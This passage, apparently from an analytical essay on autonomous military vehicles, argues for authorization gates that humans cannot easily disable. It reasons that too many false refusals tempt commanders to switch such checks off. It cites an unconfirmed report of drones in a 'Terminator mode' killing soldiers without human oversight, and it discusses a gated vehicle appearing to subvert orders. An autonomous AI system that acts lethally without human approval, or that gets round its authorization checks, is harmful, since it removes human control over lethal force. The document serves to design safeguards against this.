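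The same calculation is a poor guide for heavy vehicles. Five hundred supply trucks in a city could kill thousands of people, so trucks near crowds would need a much lower cap or much tighter speed limits. A sensible cap would depend on the total harm the vehicles could do, estimated roughly from their mass, speed and fuel.

### Gates that commanders switch off

Every extra check adds wrong refusals, which would tempt soldiers to disable the gates. Suppose all eight functions have separate checks, a mission uses each function 50 times, and each check wrongly refuses one use in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about 33 percent of missions will have at least one wrong refusal. With only two checks of the same quality, one for the mission order and one for an attack order, about 0.2 percent will. These figures are invented, and a monitor that enforced the envelope throughout the flight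 would add some errors of its own. Even so, a few orders with broad limits are more likely to stay in use than constant requests for permission.

If human approval is only a software setting, whoever controls the settings can turn off even a well-designed authorization check. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In that mode, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Transformer notes that human involvement in today's weapons is sometimes just a software choice.

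STPA treats switching off a safeguard as a control action like any other. In the handbook's airliner example, it is unsafe for the crew to turn off the brake controller while the aircraft needs anti-skid braking. Similarly, nobody may disable an authorization gate while the vehicle can move. Mechanics could still turn the gate off for repairs, but the motors would stay disabled until it was working again. This requires hardware in the motor circuit, because software alone could run the motors without the gate.

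Commanders might object that such a gate overrides their authority. The 2021 guide recommends that program offices prevent unmanned systems from subverting an authorized human command, and a vehicle that refused an order in battle could appear to be doing so. The army's rules would have to define a command to a gated vehicle as authorized only if it carries the required signatures. They would also need to provide for reserve keyholders in different places, so that the loss of a headquarters would not give commanders a good reason to demand a way to turn the gate off.
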